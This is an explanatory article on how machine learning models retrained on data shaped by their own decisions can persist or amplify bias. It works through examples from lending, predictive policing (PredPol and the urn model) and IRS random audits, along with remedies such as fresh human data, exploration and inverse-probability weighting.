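# Reducing bias in machine learning systems that retrain on their own feedback

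## How a model comes to learn from its own decisions

Machine learning is a way of building software from examples. A developer collects past cases, each with a description and usually a *label*, the answer the software should give (such as whether a borrower repaid). An algorithm adjusts a mathematical model until its predictions match the labels as closely as possible, and the developer deploys the model on new cases. The standard theory assumes that the new cases come from the same source as the old ones and that the model does not affect them.

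That assumption rarely holds for long, because prices, habits and language change. The companies and agencies that run models therefore *retrain* them repeatedly, each time collecting newer data, fitting a new model and deploying it. One round of training, deployment and data collection is a *generation*. But the previous model was already in use when the newer data were collected. A lender's recent records describe the customers whom its last model approved. A *feedback loop* occurs when a model's outputs or decisions alter the data used to train its next version.

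*Bias* here means a systematic error or imbalance in a model's outputs, usually between groups of people, such as a speech recogniser that misunderstands foreign accents more often than native ones. A biased model does harm even if nobody retrains it. A feedback loop also raises the questions of how the bias changes over repeated retraining and whether a developer can reduce it.

### Three routes into the next training set

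The most familiar way a model comes to learn from its own decisions is by choosing the cases that later become its training data. D'Amour (2025), in *Advancing evaluation of AI systems when humans make the decisions*, recalls consulting for a company that wanted to use machine learning for very small loans. Human loan officers had made all the decisions in the company's records. Repayment records showed who was right when an officer had granted a loan that the software would have refused, but there was nothing to check when an officer had refused a loan that the software would have granted, because no loan was made. Lakkaraju and colleagues (2017) named this problem *selective labels*, meaning that outcomes exist only for the cases that a person or a system chose. *Bridging Prediction and Intervention Problems in Social Systems* (2025) gives the example of bail, where nobody can observe whether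 a defendant held in jail would have turned up for trial. Police data have the same problem, since officers mostly record crime where they patrol.

Selective labels lead to a feedback loop once a model makes the decisions and its developer retrains it on the results. If a lender's model wrongly rates a group as risky, the lender approves few applicants from that group and so collects little of the evidence that would expose the mistake.

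A model's outputs can also become training labels or examples. *Data Feedback Loops* (Taori and Hashimoto, 2022) describes an image-tagging model trained on public photos. Some users let the model tag their new photos and post them online, and the developer later scrapes those photos to train an update. If the model tends to tag female doctors as nurses, the new training data contain that error as though a person had made it. Taori and Hashimoto note that Google researchers were worried enough about this to watermark their translation system's output so they could keep it out of later training sets. *Fairness Feedback Loops* (Wyllie, Shumailov and Papernot, 2024) describes the same process as pollution, in which a model's mistakes enter the "ground truth" used to train its successors. In models that generate images or text, this can end in *model collapse*, the loss of rare cases and then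 of most variety.

Finally, people who get bad service may leave. A voice assistant that keeps misunderstanding non-native speakers will lose some of them, and its developer will then collect fewer recordings of the accents it handles worst. This *user attrition* is hard for the developer to notice because average service quality can look fine, or even improve, once dissatisfied users have left.

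### Five types of loop

Pagan, Baumann and colleagues (2023), in *A Classification of Feedback Loops and Their Relation to Biases*, divide loops into finer categories. They treat an automated decision as the end of a pipeline: a person enters, has certain real characteristics, leaves a record of them, and eventually produces an outcome the developer can train on. A decision can feed back into any of these stages. Their classification covered every loop in the 27 papers they checked it against.

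| Loop | What the decision changes | Everyday example |
|---|---|---|
| Sampling | Who enters the system | Non-native speakers stop using a voice assistant |
| Individual | The person's real characteristics | A reader's political opinions shift with the news articles a site recommends |
| Feature | The recorded facts about the person | A credit score rises after the borrower repays a loan |
| Outcome | The result that the model predicts | A high interest rate makes a borrower more likely to default |
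| ML model | The data that reach the next training set | An employer learns about the skills only of those it hired |

Several of these feedback loops can run at once. A lending decision may change an applicant's finances, credit score and chance of default, as well as the lender's data and the pool of people who apply. Under a strict reading of the definitions, a photo tag that a model generates and that is later used as a training label belongs to the ML model loop, though Pagan and colleagues' typical examples of that loop (hiring, lending and policing) all involve missing outcomes.

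Their main finding is that feedback loops can reinforce, perpetuate or even reduce bias. They show this with a simulated platform of 1,000 users in two groups. The platform recommends an item whenever it predicts that a user's interest is above 0.5 on a scale from 0 to 1. In most runs, the average interest is 0.7 in group 1 and 0.3 in group 2.

In a sampling loop, users who receive no recommendation leave, and newcomers tend to come from whichever group is already larger. Group 2 shrinks from 504 users to 89 over 10,000 steps and stays there. The groups were balanced in size at the start, so the loop itself produced the imbalance. In an outcome loop, a recommendation makes a click more likely and its absence makes one less likely. Pagan and colleagues find that predictions then drift to about 0.2 above group 1's true interest and 0.2 below group 2's.

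The feature loop, by contrast, reduces bias in its simulation. Both groups have the same average interest, but the platform's records understate group 2's by 0.2. Each recommendation adds new information about what users like, and after 50,000 steps the understatement is gone. This result depends on the assumption that the new information is accurate for both groups. If new measurements had the same bias as the old records, the error would presumably remain. The simulations show what each type of loop can do, but not how often loops in real systems increase or reduce bias.

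### Predictions that change what they predict

The general theory of such systems is called *performative prediction*. Perdomo, Zrnic and colleagues (2020), in *Performative Prediction*, call a prediction performative when it influences its own target. For example, when a bank charges an applicant a high interest rate because it judges them risky, the high rate makes default more likely. Predictions can also make themselves wrong. Hardt and Mendler-Dünner (2023), in *Performative Prediction*, give the example of a forecast that a road will be clear, which sends drivers onto it.

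Formally, each model θ brings about its own distribution of data, D(θ), and retraining means choosing the next model to minimise the average error on the data that the current one brought about:

θₜ₊₁ = the θ with the smallest expected error on D(θₜ)

A model is *performatively stable* if retraining it on the data it influences returns the same model. Perdomo and colleagues prove that repeated retraining reaches a stable model when the model's influence on the data is small enough and the loss function is smooth and strongly convex.

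A stable outcome is not necessarily a good one. Perdomo and colleagues use the example of a biased coin, whose effect can be shown with hypothetical numbers. Suppose two groups would have success rates of 70% and 30% without a model, and that a prediction shifts a person's chance of success from that baseline by a fifth of the prediction's distance from 50%. The first model correctly predicts 70% and 30%, but deploying it moves the actual rates to 74% and 26%. Retraining moves them further, until they settle at 75% and 25%. The predictions are then exactly right, but the gap between the groups has grown from 40 points to 50. Hardt and Mendler-Dünner compare stable points to echo chambers because nothing in the data contradicts the model.

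Newer theory gives more reason for optimism about retraining. Hardt (2026), in *Retraining Seeks Stable Signals*, proves that even a model with a very strong influence on its data can converge, given a suitable penalty on large predictions. It converges towards the part of the outcome that does not depend on the model, such as the intrinsic quality of a video rather than the boost from prominent display. The level of the predictions may be off, but their ranking is preserved. This is less reassuring for bias between groups, because the simple version of the result assumes that the model influences everyone equally. Where its influence varies from person to person, Hardt's formula scales each prediction by a different factor, which can change the ranking.

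### Persistence and amplification

A bias *persists* if it stays the same size from one generation of the model to the next, and is *amplified* if it grows. The two are easy to confuse because the tenth model is biased either way, but they call for different amounts of intervention.

Taori and Hashimoto give the example of a set of photos of female healthcare workers, two thirds of them labelled as nurses and one third as doctors, with nothing in the pictures to tell them apart. A model built to be right as often as possible will label every new photo "nurse", because that is always the more likely answer. Adding its labels to the training data raises the share of nurses above two thirds. A model that instead samples, labelling a random two thirds of the photos as nurses, leaves the ratio unchanged. It is less accurate on individual photos, but the bias persists without growing.

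Bias can come from society through the data, from the training step, or from the feedback loop. In *On the Societal Impact of Machine Learning*, Baumann (2025) describes bias of the first kind, which was present before any retraining. A widely used healthcare algorithm used the cost of past care as a proxy for medical need and consequently favoured white patients over Black ones.

Glickman and Sharot (2024), in *How human–AI feedback loops alter human perceptual, emotional and social judgements*, separated the bias a model inherits from the bias its training adds. They showed 50 people arrays of 12 faces for half a second and asked whether the faces were on average more sad or more happy. Exactly half the arrays were sadder, but people answered "more sad" 53% of the time. An image-recognition network trained on their answers classified arrays as "more sad" 65% of the time. The network inherited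 three percentage points of bias from the answers, and training added another twelve.

Glickman and Sharot then varied the labels. When the labels were accurate except for a 3-point tilt towards "sad", the network's bias was also 3 points. When the labels were random with the same tilt, the network classified every array as sad, because the arrays held no information about their labels and "sad" was slightly more common. This looks like the same mechanism as with the nurses, in which a small imbalance matters more when the data contain less information about the individual case. If so, amplification should be worst for groups whose data are sparse or badly measured.

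Measures of a model's overall quality apparently don't reveal growing bias. In *The Fairness Collapse Phenomenon* (2026), language models trained repeatedly on synthetic text showed growing disparities between demographic groups even as their perplexity, a standard measure of how well a model predicts text, improved. Developers therefore have to measure bias directly in each generation of the model.

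### A five per cent loss, repeated

A small error can compound when each model trains on the previous model's labels. Suppose half of a group's applicants are creditworthy (the positive label), and each model labels 5% of the positives in its training data as negative. The first model trains on correct data, with 50% positives, and labels 47.5% of applicants positive. If each later model trains only on the previous model's labels, the second labels about 45.1% positive, and the share after *t* generations is 50% × 0.95ᵗ.

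Now suppose that half of each new training set is *fresh human data*, meaning examples that people labelled correctly without the model's help. The next share is then the average of 95% of the current share and 50%.

| Retrainings | Positives in training data, model's labels only | Positives in training data, half fresh human data |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 50.0% | 50.0% |
| 1 | 47.5% | 48.8% |
| 2 | 45.1% | 48.2% |
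| 5 | 38.7% | 47.7% |
| 10 | 29.9% | 47.6% |

The share never stops falling without human data, but adding human data makes it settle near 47.6%, where the fresh labels add as much as the model removes. The share in the model's own output is slightly lower, at about 45.2%, because the model still loses 5% of the share in its training data.

Taori and Hashimoto prove a general bound of this kind. If each round adds *m* human-labelled and *k* model-labelled examples, and a single training step distorts the measured bias by at most δ, the total distortion cannot exceed δ × (m + k)/m. In the example, δ is 2.5 points and m equals k, so the limit is 5 points, close to the actual shortfall of 4.8. The limit rises sharply when the proportion of human data is small. If only a tenth of each training set were human-labelled, the share of positives would settle at about 34.5%.

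Fresh data reduce inherited errors more effectively than new ones. Hardt analyses a loop in which every model reproduces its training data perfectly, so training adds no new error. If such a model starts out wrong and trains only on its own output, the error stays the same. If half of each new training set is fresh, the error halves with every generation and eventually vanishes. In the 5% example, the error cannot vanish because each training step introduces it again.

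All of this assumes that the human labels are right and independent of the model. In a later stage of the faces experiment, Glickman and Sharot had new participants give their own answer before seeing the network's. These participants said "more sad" 49.9% of the time at first and 61.4% by the last block of trials, having picked up the network's bias. *Language Models Embody and Amplify Human Cognitive Distortions* (2026) describes a similar effect in hiring experiments, where participants largely adopted the racial preferences of a moderately biased system. Labels from people who work alongside a model all day may therefore be less independent of it than they seem.

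### Two families of remedy

Some remedies add data that the loop leaves out or under-represents, most simply fresh human data. When the problem is selective labels, the equivalent is *exploration*, which means choosing some cases that the model would not select, to learn their outcomes. For example, a lender might grant a few loans that its model would reject. *Optimal Policies for the Homogeneous Selective Labels Problem* (2020) connects this to bandit theory, the branch of statistics that covers problems like that of a gambler who must try unfamiliar slot machines to find out what they pay. The lender loses money when these loans fail, and a default can also hurt the borrower.

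A model can also learn about a group by accident. In Pagan and colleagues' simulation of an ML model loop, the platform learned about group 2 only because random noise in its records occasionally made a member of that group look interested enough to receive a recommendation. The prediction error for group 2 eventually approached zero, but long after the error for group 1 had.

*Quota sampling* takes fewer resources. The developer fills each training batch with fixed shares of each group and label, for example a quarter each of positive and negative cases from two groups. In the 5% example, a quota of half positives would hold the training share at 50% and the model's output at 47.5%, with no compounding. But someone has to know that half is the right share, and the quota can only draw on cases already in the pool, where the positives that earlier models missed are still labeled negative.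 If those positives were unusual, the quota will be filled with repeated copies of the usual ones.

The other family of methods adapts to the feedback by correcting the training or the outputs for how the data were collected. Having a model sample its labels, as with the nurses, corrects the outputs. The best-known way to correct the training is *inverse-probability weighting*, which weights each observation in inverse proportion to its chance of being collected. For example, a lender might have 100 applicants with steady jobs, of whom 90% would repay, and 100 without, of whom 60% would. The true repayment rate across all 200 is 75%. The lender approves 80 of the first group and 20 of the second, picked at random within each group, and sees 72 and 12 of them repay.

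- Unweighted: (72 + 12) / (80 + 20) = 84%
- Weighted by 1/0.8 and 1/0.2: (72 × 1.25 + 12 × 5) / (80 × 1.25 + 20 × 5) = 150/200 = 75%

The method relies on two assumptions, as do the exact estimates in *Identification and Inference for Algorithmic Frontiers with Selective Labels* (2026). The first is that, among people with the same recorded characteristics, selection is unrelated to the outcome ("missing at random"). This fails if a judge acts on something noticed in the courtroom but not recorded in the file, and the data may then only narrow the answer to a range. The second is that every kind of case had a real chance of selection ("overlap"). If the lender had approved nobody without a steady job, there would be no repayment data from that group to weight.

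De-Arteaga, Dubrawski and Chouldechova (2018), in *Learning under selective labels in the presence of expert consistency*, warn that standard corrections often fail under selective labels even when the records contain everything relevant. They propose filling in some of the missing labels with experts' judgement where the experts consistently agree. This helps if the experts are right, but if they share a prejudice, it would add that prejudice to the data.

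Exploration can provide the known selection probabilities that weighting needs. For example, a lender can approve, at random, one in twenty of the applicants its model would refuse. It then knows their chance of selection exactly and can give each approved applicant a weight of 20. This makes the estimate noisier, because a single unexpected default counts as twenty.

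## Police patrols sent where police have already found crime

Predictive policing software uses records of past crime to forecast where crime will happen next, and police departments use the forecasts to decide where to patrol. Many of the records come from residents who call the police, but some come from officers who see crimes on patrol. Officers will record more crimes in an area with more patrols, even if it has no more crime than other areas. In this section, bias means the gap between an area's share of patrols and its share of crime.

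Most of the research concerns PredPol, a program that professors at the University of California, Los Angeles, developed and released in 2011. The Markup (2021) calls it one of the first such programs and reportedly the most widely used. Its algorithm comes from models of earthquake aftershocks. It divides a city into boxes 500 feet on a side and predicts a crime rate for each:

predicted rate at time t = μ + Σ θω e^(−ω(t − tᵢ))

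Here μ is the box's constant background rate, and the sum adds a temporary increase for each crime recorded there at an earlier time tᵢ. θ sets the size of the increase, and ω sets how fast it fades. The inputs are the type, place and time of recorded crimes, and do not include race.

### Drug crime in Oakland

Lum and Isaac (2016), in *To predict and serve?*, ran this algorithm on the Oakland police department's records of drug crime. They combined a national health survey with a simulated population that matched the city's demographics, and estimated that people used drugs at similar rates across Oakland. In the police records, however, two largely non-white, low-income areas, around West Oakland and International Boulevard, had about 200 times as many drug arrests as the areas outside them.

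Lum and Isaac had the algorithm choose target areas for every day of 2011. Black residents would have experienced targeted policing at roughly twice the rate of white residents, and residents of other races at 1.5 times the white rate, although estimated drug use was about equal across these groups.

Up to this point, the algorithm only carried an existing bias into new patrols. There was no feedback loop, because the records stayed the same wherever the patrols went. To add one, Lum and Isaac increased the crimes recorded in each targeted area by 20% and included the extra crimes in the following days' training data. The gap between the predicted crime rate in the targeted areas and the rate elsewhere then kept growing.

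A PredPol representative defended the software in Mic's *Crime-prediction tool PredPol amplifies racially biased policing, study shows*, saying that it does not forecast drug crime because officers can enforce drug laws selectively. Lum replied in the Human Rights Data Analysis Group's *FAQs on Predictive Policing and Bias* that the feedback result does not depend on drugs or on the estimates of who uses them. Even if the records start out representative, extra discoveries in the targeted areas will make them unrepresentative. That seems right, but the simulation assumed that patrols would find 20% more crime and did not test whether they do.

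### The urn model

*Runaway Feedback Loops in Predictive Policing* (Ensign, Friedler and colleagues, 2018) reduces the problem to a model that can be solved exactly. One police officer covers two areas, A and B. An urn holds a red ball for each crime on record in A and a black ball for each crime on record in B. Every morning the officer draws a ball, puts it back and patrols the matching area. If the officer finds a crime there, another ball of that colour goes into the urn. The share of red balls is therefore both the current estimate of A's share of crime and the chance that the officer goes to A the next day. Ensign and colleagues want this share to match A's true share of crime. They generously assume that a visiting officer finds crime at the area's true rate.

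Suppose the two areas have the same crime rate, so that the right share is 50%. If 60% of the balls are red, the officer goes to A on 60% of days and makes about 60% of all discoveries there, so the estimate stays about the same. The share of red balls varies by chance at first, then settles because each new ball matters less as the urn fills up. If the urn starts with *a* red balls and *b* black ones, the long-run share is a random draw from a Beta(*a*, *b*) distribution, which depends only on those starting numbers. With one ball of each colour, every final share from 0 to 100% is equally likely. With 60 red and 40 black, the final share will usually lie between 50% and 70%. On average, further patrolling does not correct the initial bias.

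Now suppose that a visit turns up a crime 10% of the time in A and 11% of the time in B. A's true share of crime is 10/21, or 0.476. If the current share of red balls is *x*, the expected share of red among newly added balls is:

0.10x / (0.10x + 0.11(1 − x))

When *x* is 0.5, this comes to 0.476, which is the right answer. But once the share of red balls in the urn has fallen to 0.476, the officer visits A less often, and the share of red among new balls drops to 0.452. At every value between 0 and 1, the share of red among new balls is lower than the share already in the urn, so the estimate keeps falling towards zero. Ensign and colleagues prove that it converges to zero with probability one, which means that a difference of one percentage point in crime rates eventually puts every patrol in B.

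The drift can be very slow. If the urn starts with 100 balls of each colour and follows its average path, a third of the balls are still red after officers have found about 200,000 crimes in B. The drift is faster when the areas differ more or when old records expire, as they do in PredPol.

### Adding residents' reports

Residents report crimes wherever the officer happens to be. Ensign and colleagues give these reports a weight w_r and the officer's discoveries a weight w_d, with the two weights adding up to 1, and assume that reports also reflect the true crime rates λ_A and λ_B. Reports from both areas enter the urn every day, but discoveries come only from the area that the officer visited. The urn settles where the share of red balls equals the expected share of red among new ones:

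x = (w_r λ_A + w_d λ_A x) / (w_r(λ_A + λ_B) + w_d(λ_A x + λ_B(1 − x)))

This is a quadratic equation. If *s* is A's true share of crime and κ is w_r(λ_A + λ_B) / w_d(λ_B − λ_A), the solution is:

x = (1 + κ)/2 − √(((1 + κ)/2)² − sκ)

When the rates are 10% and 11% and the weights are equal, κ is 21, so *x* = 11 − √(121 − 10) = 0.464. Other weights give the following shares.

| Weight on police discoveries | A's share of patrols (true share of crime: 0.476) |
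|---|---|
| 0 | 0.476 |
| 0.5 | 0.464 |
| 0.9 | 0.376 |
| 0.99 | 0.090 |
| 1 | 0 |

Even a small weight on accurate reports prevents the complete runaway. If the two areas have equal crime, it also brings the estimate back to 50% in the long run, whatever the starting records.

How much bias remains depends on how much of the data comes from patrols. *Improving the Fairness of Deep-Learning, Short-term Crime Prediction with Under-reporting-aware Models* (2024) states that around 80% of reported crimes come from victims or witnesses and about 6% from police on the scene. If the urn received discoveries and reports in that ratio, A would get 0.474 of patrols, almost exactly its true share. In this model, the loop is therefore weak for crimes that victims report themselves, like burglary, and strong for offences that officers tend to discover by being there, such as drug possession or traffic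 violations.

### Discounting what patrols find

The officer visits A with probability *x*, so discoveries in A arrive at a rate of xλ_A and discoveries in B at a rate of (1 − x)λ_B. To recover the true ratio of λ_A to λ_B, one has to get rid of the *x* and the 1 − *x*. Ensign and colleagues do this by throwing some discoveries away. After each discovery, the officer draws another ball and records the crime only if the new ball's colour differs from that of the area visited. A discovery in A then counts with probability 1 − *x*, and a discovery in B with probability *x*:

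- Recorded discoveries in A: x(1 − x)λ_A
- Recorded discoveries in B: (1 − x)xλ_B

The factor x(1 − x) is the same for both areas, so the recorded discoveries have the true ratio.

For example, suppose two areas have equal crime but A gets 90% of the patrols. Of 100 discoveries, about 90 will be in A and 10 in B. Keeping 10% of those from A and 90% of those from B leaves nine from each. The method is closely related to inverse-probability weighting but throws away more data, in this case 82 of the 100 discoveries. If A got 99% of the patrols, the method would discard about 98.

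Residents' reports need no such discount, because the patrol's location does not affect which ones come in. Ensign and colleagues' method for mixed data also gives extra weight to reports from the area the officer did not visit.

A police department can use this correction without changing its forecasting software, because the correction filters the data before it enters the software. But the department needs to know how likely a patrol was to visit each area, and its records have to show whether a resident reported each crime or an officer discovered it.

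Visit probabilities may be hard to obtain. In Ensign and colleagues' simulations, the officer goes to an area chosen at random, with probability proportional to its predicted crime. In the large American city studied in Jabri's *Algorithmic Policing* (2023), PredPol instead marked the 24 highest-risk boxes in each district for every shift. If officers followed such a map strictly, they would always visit some boxes and never visit others. The filter would then discard every discovery from the visited boxes, and the other boxes would produce none. Choosing some patrols at random would solve this, as random audits do for a tax authority. The city also kept no record of where its patrols went.

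### Simulations of the correction

Ensign and colleagues tested the correction on Lum and Isaac's Oakland data. They paired the area with the most recorded drug incidents (609) first with the second-highest area (379) and then with a randomly chosen area that had only 7. They used estimated daily drug use as the true crime rate, which was 3.69 incidents in the highest area, 2.82 in the second-highest and 2.36 in the random one. The highest area should therefore get 56.7% of patrols in the first pairing and 61.0% in the second.

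They ran the urn simulation 1,000 times, for 1,000 days each. Every ball had a 1% chance of being removed each day, to imitate PredPol's limited memory. When only discovered crimes were counted, the uncorrected urn eventually sent every patrol to the busiest area in both pairings. When reported crimes were also counted at equal weight, it still settled on the wrong shares, which by the formula above would be about 60% and 66%. With the correction, it appeared to converge to the right shares. The second pairing is the harder test, because almost 99% of the crime in the starting records was in the busiest area.

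Ensign and colleagues then replaced the urn with the PredPol algorithm and simulated a year of patrols 300 times. Without the correction, the predicted shares varied widely from run to run and did not settle at the right values. Adding reports did not fully solve the problem. With filtered inputs, the predictions were still noisy but fluctuated around the right shares.

These results are good evidence that the correction removes the feedback loop when its assumptions hold. In every simulation, though, officers and residents record crime at its true rate. Ensign and colleagues warn that if they don't, runaway feedback remains a problem and the correction may stop working.

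### Unequal reporting in Bogotá

American victims report about 63% of robberies to the police but only 25% of rapes and sexual assaults, according to survey figures in *The effect of differential victim crime reporting on predictive policing systems* (Akpinar, De-Arteaga and Chouldechova, 2021). The paper examines how these differences affect a system that uses only victims' reports, as PredPol and other vendors say theirs do. Such a system doesn't use crimes discovered by police, so those discoveries can't set off a runaway feedback loop, and Ensign and colleagues' filter has nothing to remove.

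Akpinar and colleagues based their simulation on a 2014 survey of about 10,000 people in Bogotá, Colombia. Depending on the district, 5% to 18% of residents had been victims of crime in the half-year the survey covered, and 13% to 33% of victims had reported it. They simulated six years of crime to match these rates, deleted the crimes that nobody would have reported, and trained a model similar to PredPol's on the rest. Each day the model picked the 50 one-square-kilometre cells with the highest predicted crime as hot spots.

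The model gave each district about the right number of hot spots when it had data on every crime, but when it had only reported crimes, the hot spots shifted to districts where people report more. Usaquén, where victims reported 13% of crimes, got about a fifth of the hot spots it should have had, while Kennedy, where they reported 28%, got 26% too many. A cell in the low-reporting district of Rafael Uribe Uribe needed on average 2.7 times as much actual crime as a cell in Kennedy to count as a hot spot. A much simpler model, based on a moving average of past crime in each cell, had similar biases.

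Dividing each prediction by the district's reporting rate brought the number of hot spots in most districts closer to the truth, but the model often picked the wrong cells within a district. Suppose two cells each had ten crimes and victims report 20% of them. By chance, the police might hear of one crime in one cell and three in the other. Dividing by 0.2 turns these into estimates of 5 and 15, which are right on average but wrong for both cells. Akpinar and colleagues conclude that a full correction would need reporting rates for every cell, which no realistic survey could supply. Existing surveys also ask people where they live, not where the crime happened.

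This bias did not follow class lines. Usaquén is one of Bogotá's wealthiest districts, and the districts that received too many hot spots ranged from middle class to working class. The pattern may differ elsewhere. Akpinar and colleagues cite a study of Milwaukee, where residents of Black neighbourhoods in particular became much less likely to report crime after news broke of police violence against an unarmed Black man. If policing changes how much people report, reports are part of a feedback loop too, and heavy-handed policing could make an area look safer than it is.

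Research from 2026 still has trouble accounting for unreported crime. *A Comparative Simulation Study of the Fairness and Accuracy of Predictive Policing* (2026), which simulates patrols in Baltimore, treats the police database as a complete record of crime and applies the same reporting rate to every neighbourhood. It lists both assumptions among its limitations and adds that the systems' bias might reverse direction over longer periods. *Urban Representation Learning for Identifying Potential Disparities in Crime Reporting* (2026) compares each area's reporting with that of similar areas and flags the unusual ones for closer inspection, but it does not estimate how much crime is missing.

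### The Los Angeles trial

The best-known field evidence on bias comes from a randomised trial in three divisions of the Los Angeles Police Department between November 2011 and January 2013. Each day, officers received a map of 20 target boxes for burglary, car theft and theft from cars. The map came from either the algorithm or a human analyst, selected at random, and the officers did not know which. Brantingham, Valasik and Mohler (2018) analysed the arrests in *Does Predictive Policing Lead to Biased Arrests?* The Markup attributes this research to PredPol's founders.

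The ethnic make-up of people arrested did not differ significantly between algorithm days and analyst days, either across the divisions (p = 0.70) or inside the target boxes (p = 0.40). Officers made about twice as many arrests in the algorithm's boxes as in the analysts' boxes, but more crime also occurred in the algorithm's boxes. Arrests per crime were about the same in two divisions and lower with the algorithm in the third (8.5%, against 14.9% with the analysts). Total arrests in each division stayed level or fell slightly.

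This is reasonable evidence that switching from analysts to the algorithm did not make arrests more skewed, but much weaker evidence that the algorithm was unbiased. Brantingham and colleagues acknowledge that the trial cannot show whether arrests were already biased, and an analyst in the same department may well share the algorithm's biases. The researchers also had no data on stops and searches, and arrests make up only 1.6% of the department's roughly 1.5 million contacts with the public each year.

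The trial also could not detect a feedback loop. Algorithm days and analyst days alternated at random in the same neighbourhoods, and crimes from both went into the same records, so any bias that built up over time would have affected both kinds of day. In a system that trained on arrests, the doubling of arrests in the algorithm's boxes would make those boxes look even more dangerous in the next round.

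### Patrols that prevent crime

The urn model treats patrols purely as a way of recording crime, but police departments send them mainly to prevent it. If patrols prevent burglaries in the boxes they visit, police may record fewer burglaries there, and the algorithm then sends the next patrols elsewhere. This limits runaway growth, but Akpinar and colleagues point out that the algorithm may withdraw patrols from the places where they are working.

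The evidence on whether these patrols prevent crime is mixed. In Los Angeles, an average amount of patrolling with the algorithm's maps was associated with a 7.4% drop in crime, compared with 3.5% with the analysts' maps, but the estimates were too imprecise to show whether the two differed. Akpinar and colleagues cite a trial in Shreveport, Louisiana, that found no reduction in crime, and one in Pittsburgh where serious violent crime fell by 34% in temporary hot spots and 24% in long-standing ones. The Pittsburgh officers made only four arrests in 20,000 hot spot patrols, which suggests that such patrols do not always find much new crime.

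Jabri's study gives the most direct evidence on the direction of the feedback. In November 2019 the city added two types of burglary to the crimes that PredPol used for its daytime forecasts, which changed the boxes on officers' maps. PredPol also kept calculating boxes from the original list of crimes, without sending them to anyone. Jabri could therefore compare boxes that appeared on officers' maps with similar boxes that did not.

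Serious property and violent crime fell by about 3 incidents per 1,000 boxes per shift, from an average of 9.3, and did not appear to move to neighbouring boxes. But calls about gunshots roughly doubled, perhaps because people are more likely to call when police are nearby, or because officers heard the shots themselves. Recorded traffic incidents also seemed to rise, though this result was only marginally significant. PredPol used gunshot calls as an input in this city, so its inputs included one type of data that weakened the loop and another that strengthened it. It did not use traffic incidents, and Jabri's results suggest adding them would have been a mistake.

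Jabri, whose draft covers one city, also found a racial disparity that the Los Angeles trial had not. The extra police presence reduced arrests of white people but not of Black people for serious violent crime, and it seemed to increase arrests of Black people for traffic incidents. Brantingham and colleagues compared the algorithm with an analyst, whereas Jabri compared a box on the map with a similar box left off it.

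### Systems in use

The Markup ran the largest audit of deployed predictions. It analysed 5.9 million of the PredPol forecasts that the news site Gizmodo had found on an unsecured server, covering 38 American cities and counties between 2018 and 2021. In 20 of the 38 places, most white residents lived in areas with fewer predictions than the median. The same was true of Black residents in only four and of Latino residents in seven.

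This shows that the predictions fell unequally, but it doesn't show that a feedback loop caused the disparity. The reporters could not find out how officers used the forecasts because nearly every department refused to tell them. In the 11 departments that provided arrest data, arrest rates in predicted areas were the same on days with and without a PredPol forecast. This may be because officers often ignored the forecasts, in which case there would be little feedback to correct.

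The police may have had good reason to ignore the forecasts. The Markup's *Predictive policing software terrible at predicting crimes* (2023) examined 23,631 forecasts for Plainfield, New Jersey, all for places the police did not then patrol. Fewer than 100 matched a crime of the predicted type that someone later reported.

PredPol has turned down at least one change meant to make its patrols more even. In a 2018 study led by one of its founders, researchers estimated that in Indianapolis the algorithm would have sent two to four times as much patrol to Latino residents as to white residents, and 1.5 to 2.5 times as much to Black residents. They found a way to reduce the disparity with some loss of accuracy. Unlike Ensign and colleagues' filter, which changes the data, this method changed the algorithm. The company told The Markup that it had not adopted the change because doing so would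 reduce protection for the neighbourhoods with the most victims. It had also not shared the study with its police clients.

A department that installed a corrected system would still need its officers to follow it. In *Mislearning from Selected Crime Data*, a preliminary draft, González, De Martini and colleagues (2026) tested whether senior officers of Colombia's national police account for differences in crime reporting. The officers saw the number of reported crimes in two fictional neighbourhoods and the percentage of crimes that residents report in each, then guessed which had more crime. They were right 77% of the time when the neighbourhood with more reported crimes also had more crime, but only 41% when they had to adjust for reporting to get the correct answer.

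Some officers then received advice from an algorithm that made the adjustment for them, but on average the advice did not help. The officers who had been worst at adjusting overrode it in 69% of the cases where it mattered, though they mostly followed a different algorithm that used the reports without adjustment. An earlier draft, *Police Officers Neglect Data Selection in Crime Predictions* (2025), describes a version of the task with a feedback loop, in which choosing an area raised its reporting rate in the next round. Of the 182 captains who took part, 37% fell into a self-reinforcing habit of overestimating crime in the area with more reporting, although the true crime levels were identical.

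## Tax audits and the use of a random sample

A tax agency finds out whether a return is accurate by auditing it, but can afford to audit very few. The US Internal Revenue Service (IRS) receives roughly 150 million individual returns a year and closed about 626,000 audits of them in fiscal year 2022, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Distribution of IRS Audits by Income and Race*. If the IRS trained its models only on those audits, it would learn mostly about the kinds of taxpayers it already suspected. This section measures bias as the percentage error in an estimate of average underpayment and as the gap in audit rates between Black and other taxpayers.

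Suppose an agency audits every return for which its model predicts more than $2,000 in unpaid tax. Years ago it audited a few online sellers and found $200 each, so the model predicts $200 for that group. Online sellers have since started to hide an average of $4,000 each, but the agency does not audit them, so retraining leaves the prediction at $200. Overestimates tend to get corrected, because they lead the agency to audit the group and find less than predicted. The lasting errors are therefore underestimates for groups that the agency does not audit, unlike in policing, where patrols can inflate recorded crime in the places they visit.

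The agency can solve this by also auditing one in every thousand returns at random, whatever the model predicts. That sample will include some online sellers, and the next model can learn from their audits.

### The National Research Program

In 1994 the IRS proposed random audits of about 150,000 people. Taxpayers, Congress and the media objected that honest people would have to produce records for every line of their returns, according to *New Compliance Research Effort*, a 2002 report by the Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits federal agencies for Congress. The IRS did no new random audits of this kind for years. By 2003, GAO warned that the IRS still relied on random audits of 1988 returns, and that a large and growing number of its enforcement audits fell on people who had complied with the law. The problem was old data rather than a feedback loop, but it shows what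 can happen when a selection model gets no fresh labels.

The National Research Program began with returns for 2001. The IRS sorts returns into classes by income, self-employment and the credits claimed, picks returns at random within each class, and examines them almost line by line. It samples some classes more heavily than others, so it weights each return to make the sample represent all filers. The sample had about 45,000 returns for 2001 and around 14,000 a year from 2006 to 2015, according to GAO's 2024 report *Tax Gap*. The IRS uses the results to estimate unpaid tax and improper payments, and to update its selection models.

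The main drawbacks of random audits are the examiners' time they take and the burden they put on people who did nothing wrong. *Integrating Reward Maximization and Population Estimation* (Henderson, Chugg and colleagues, 2022) reports that about half of the random audits for 2006 to 2014 led to no meaningful change. The average underpayment across all filers was only about $1,000.

The main model trained on the sample is the Discriminant Function system (DIF), which scores returns by how likely an audit is to produce a significant adjustment. The IRS trains DIF only on the random audits, so DIF's choices of which returns to audit cannot distort what its next version learns. Bennett's *Preliminary Results of the National Research Program's Reporting Compliance Study* mentions a second set of scores, UI-DIF, that the agency developed from the earlier random audits.

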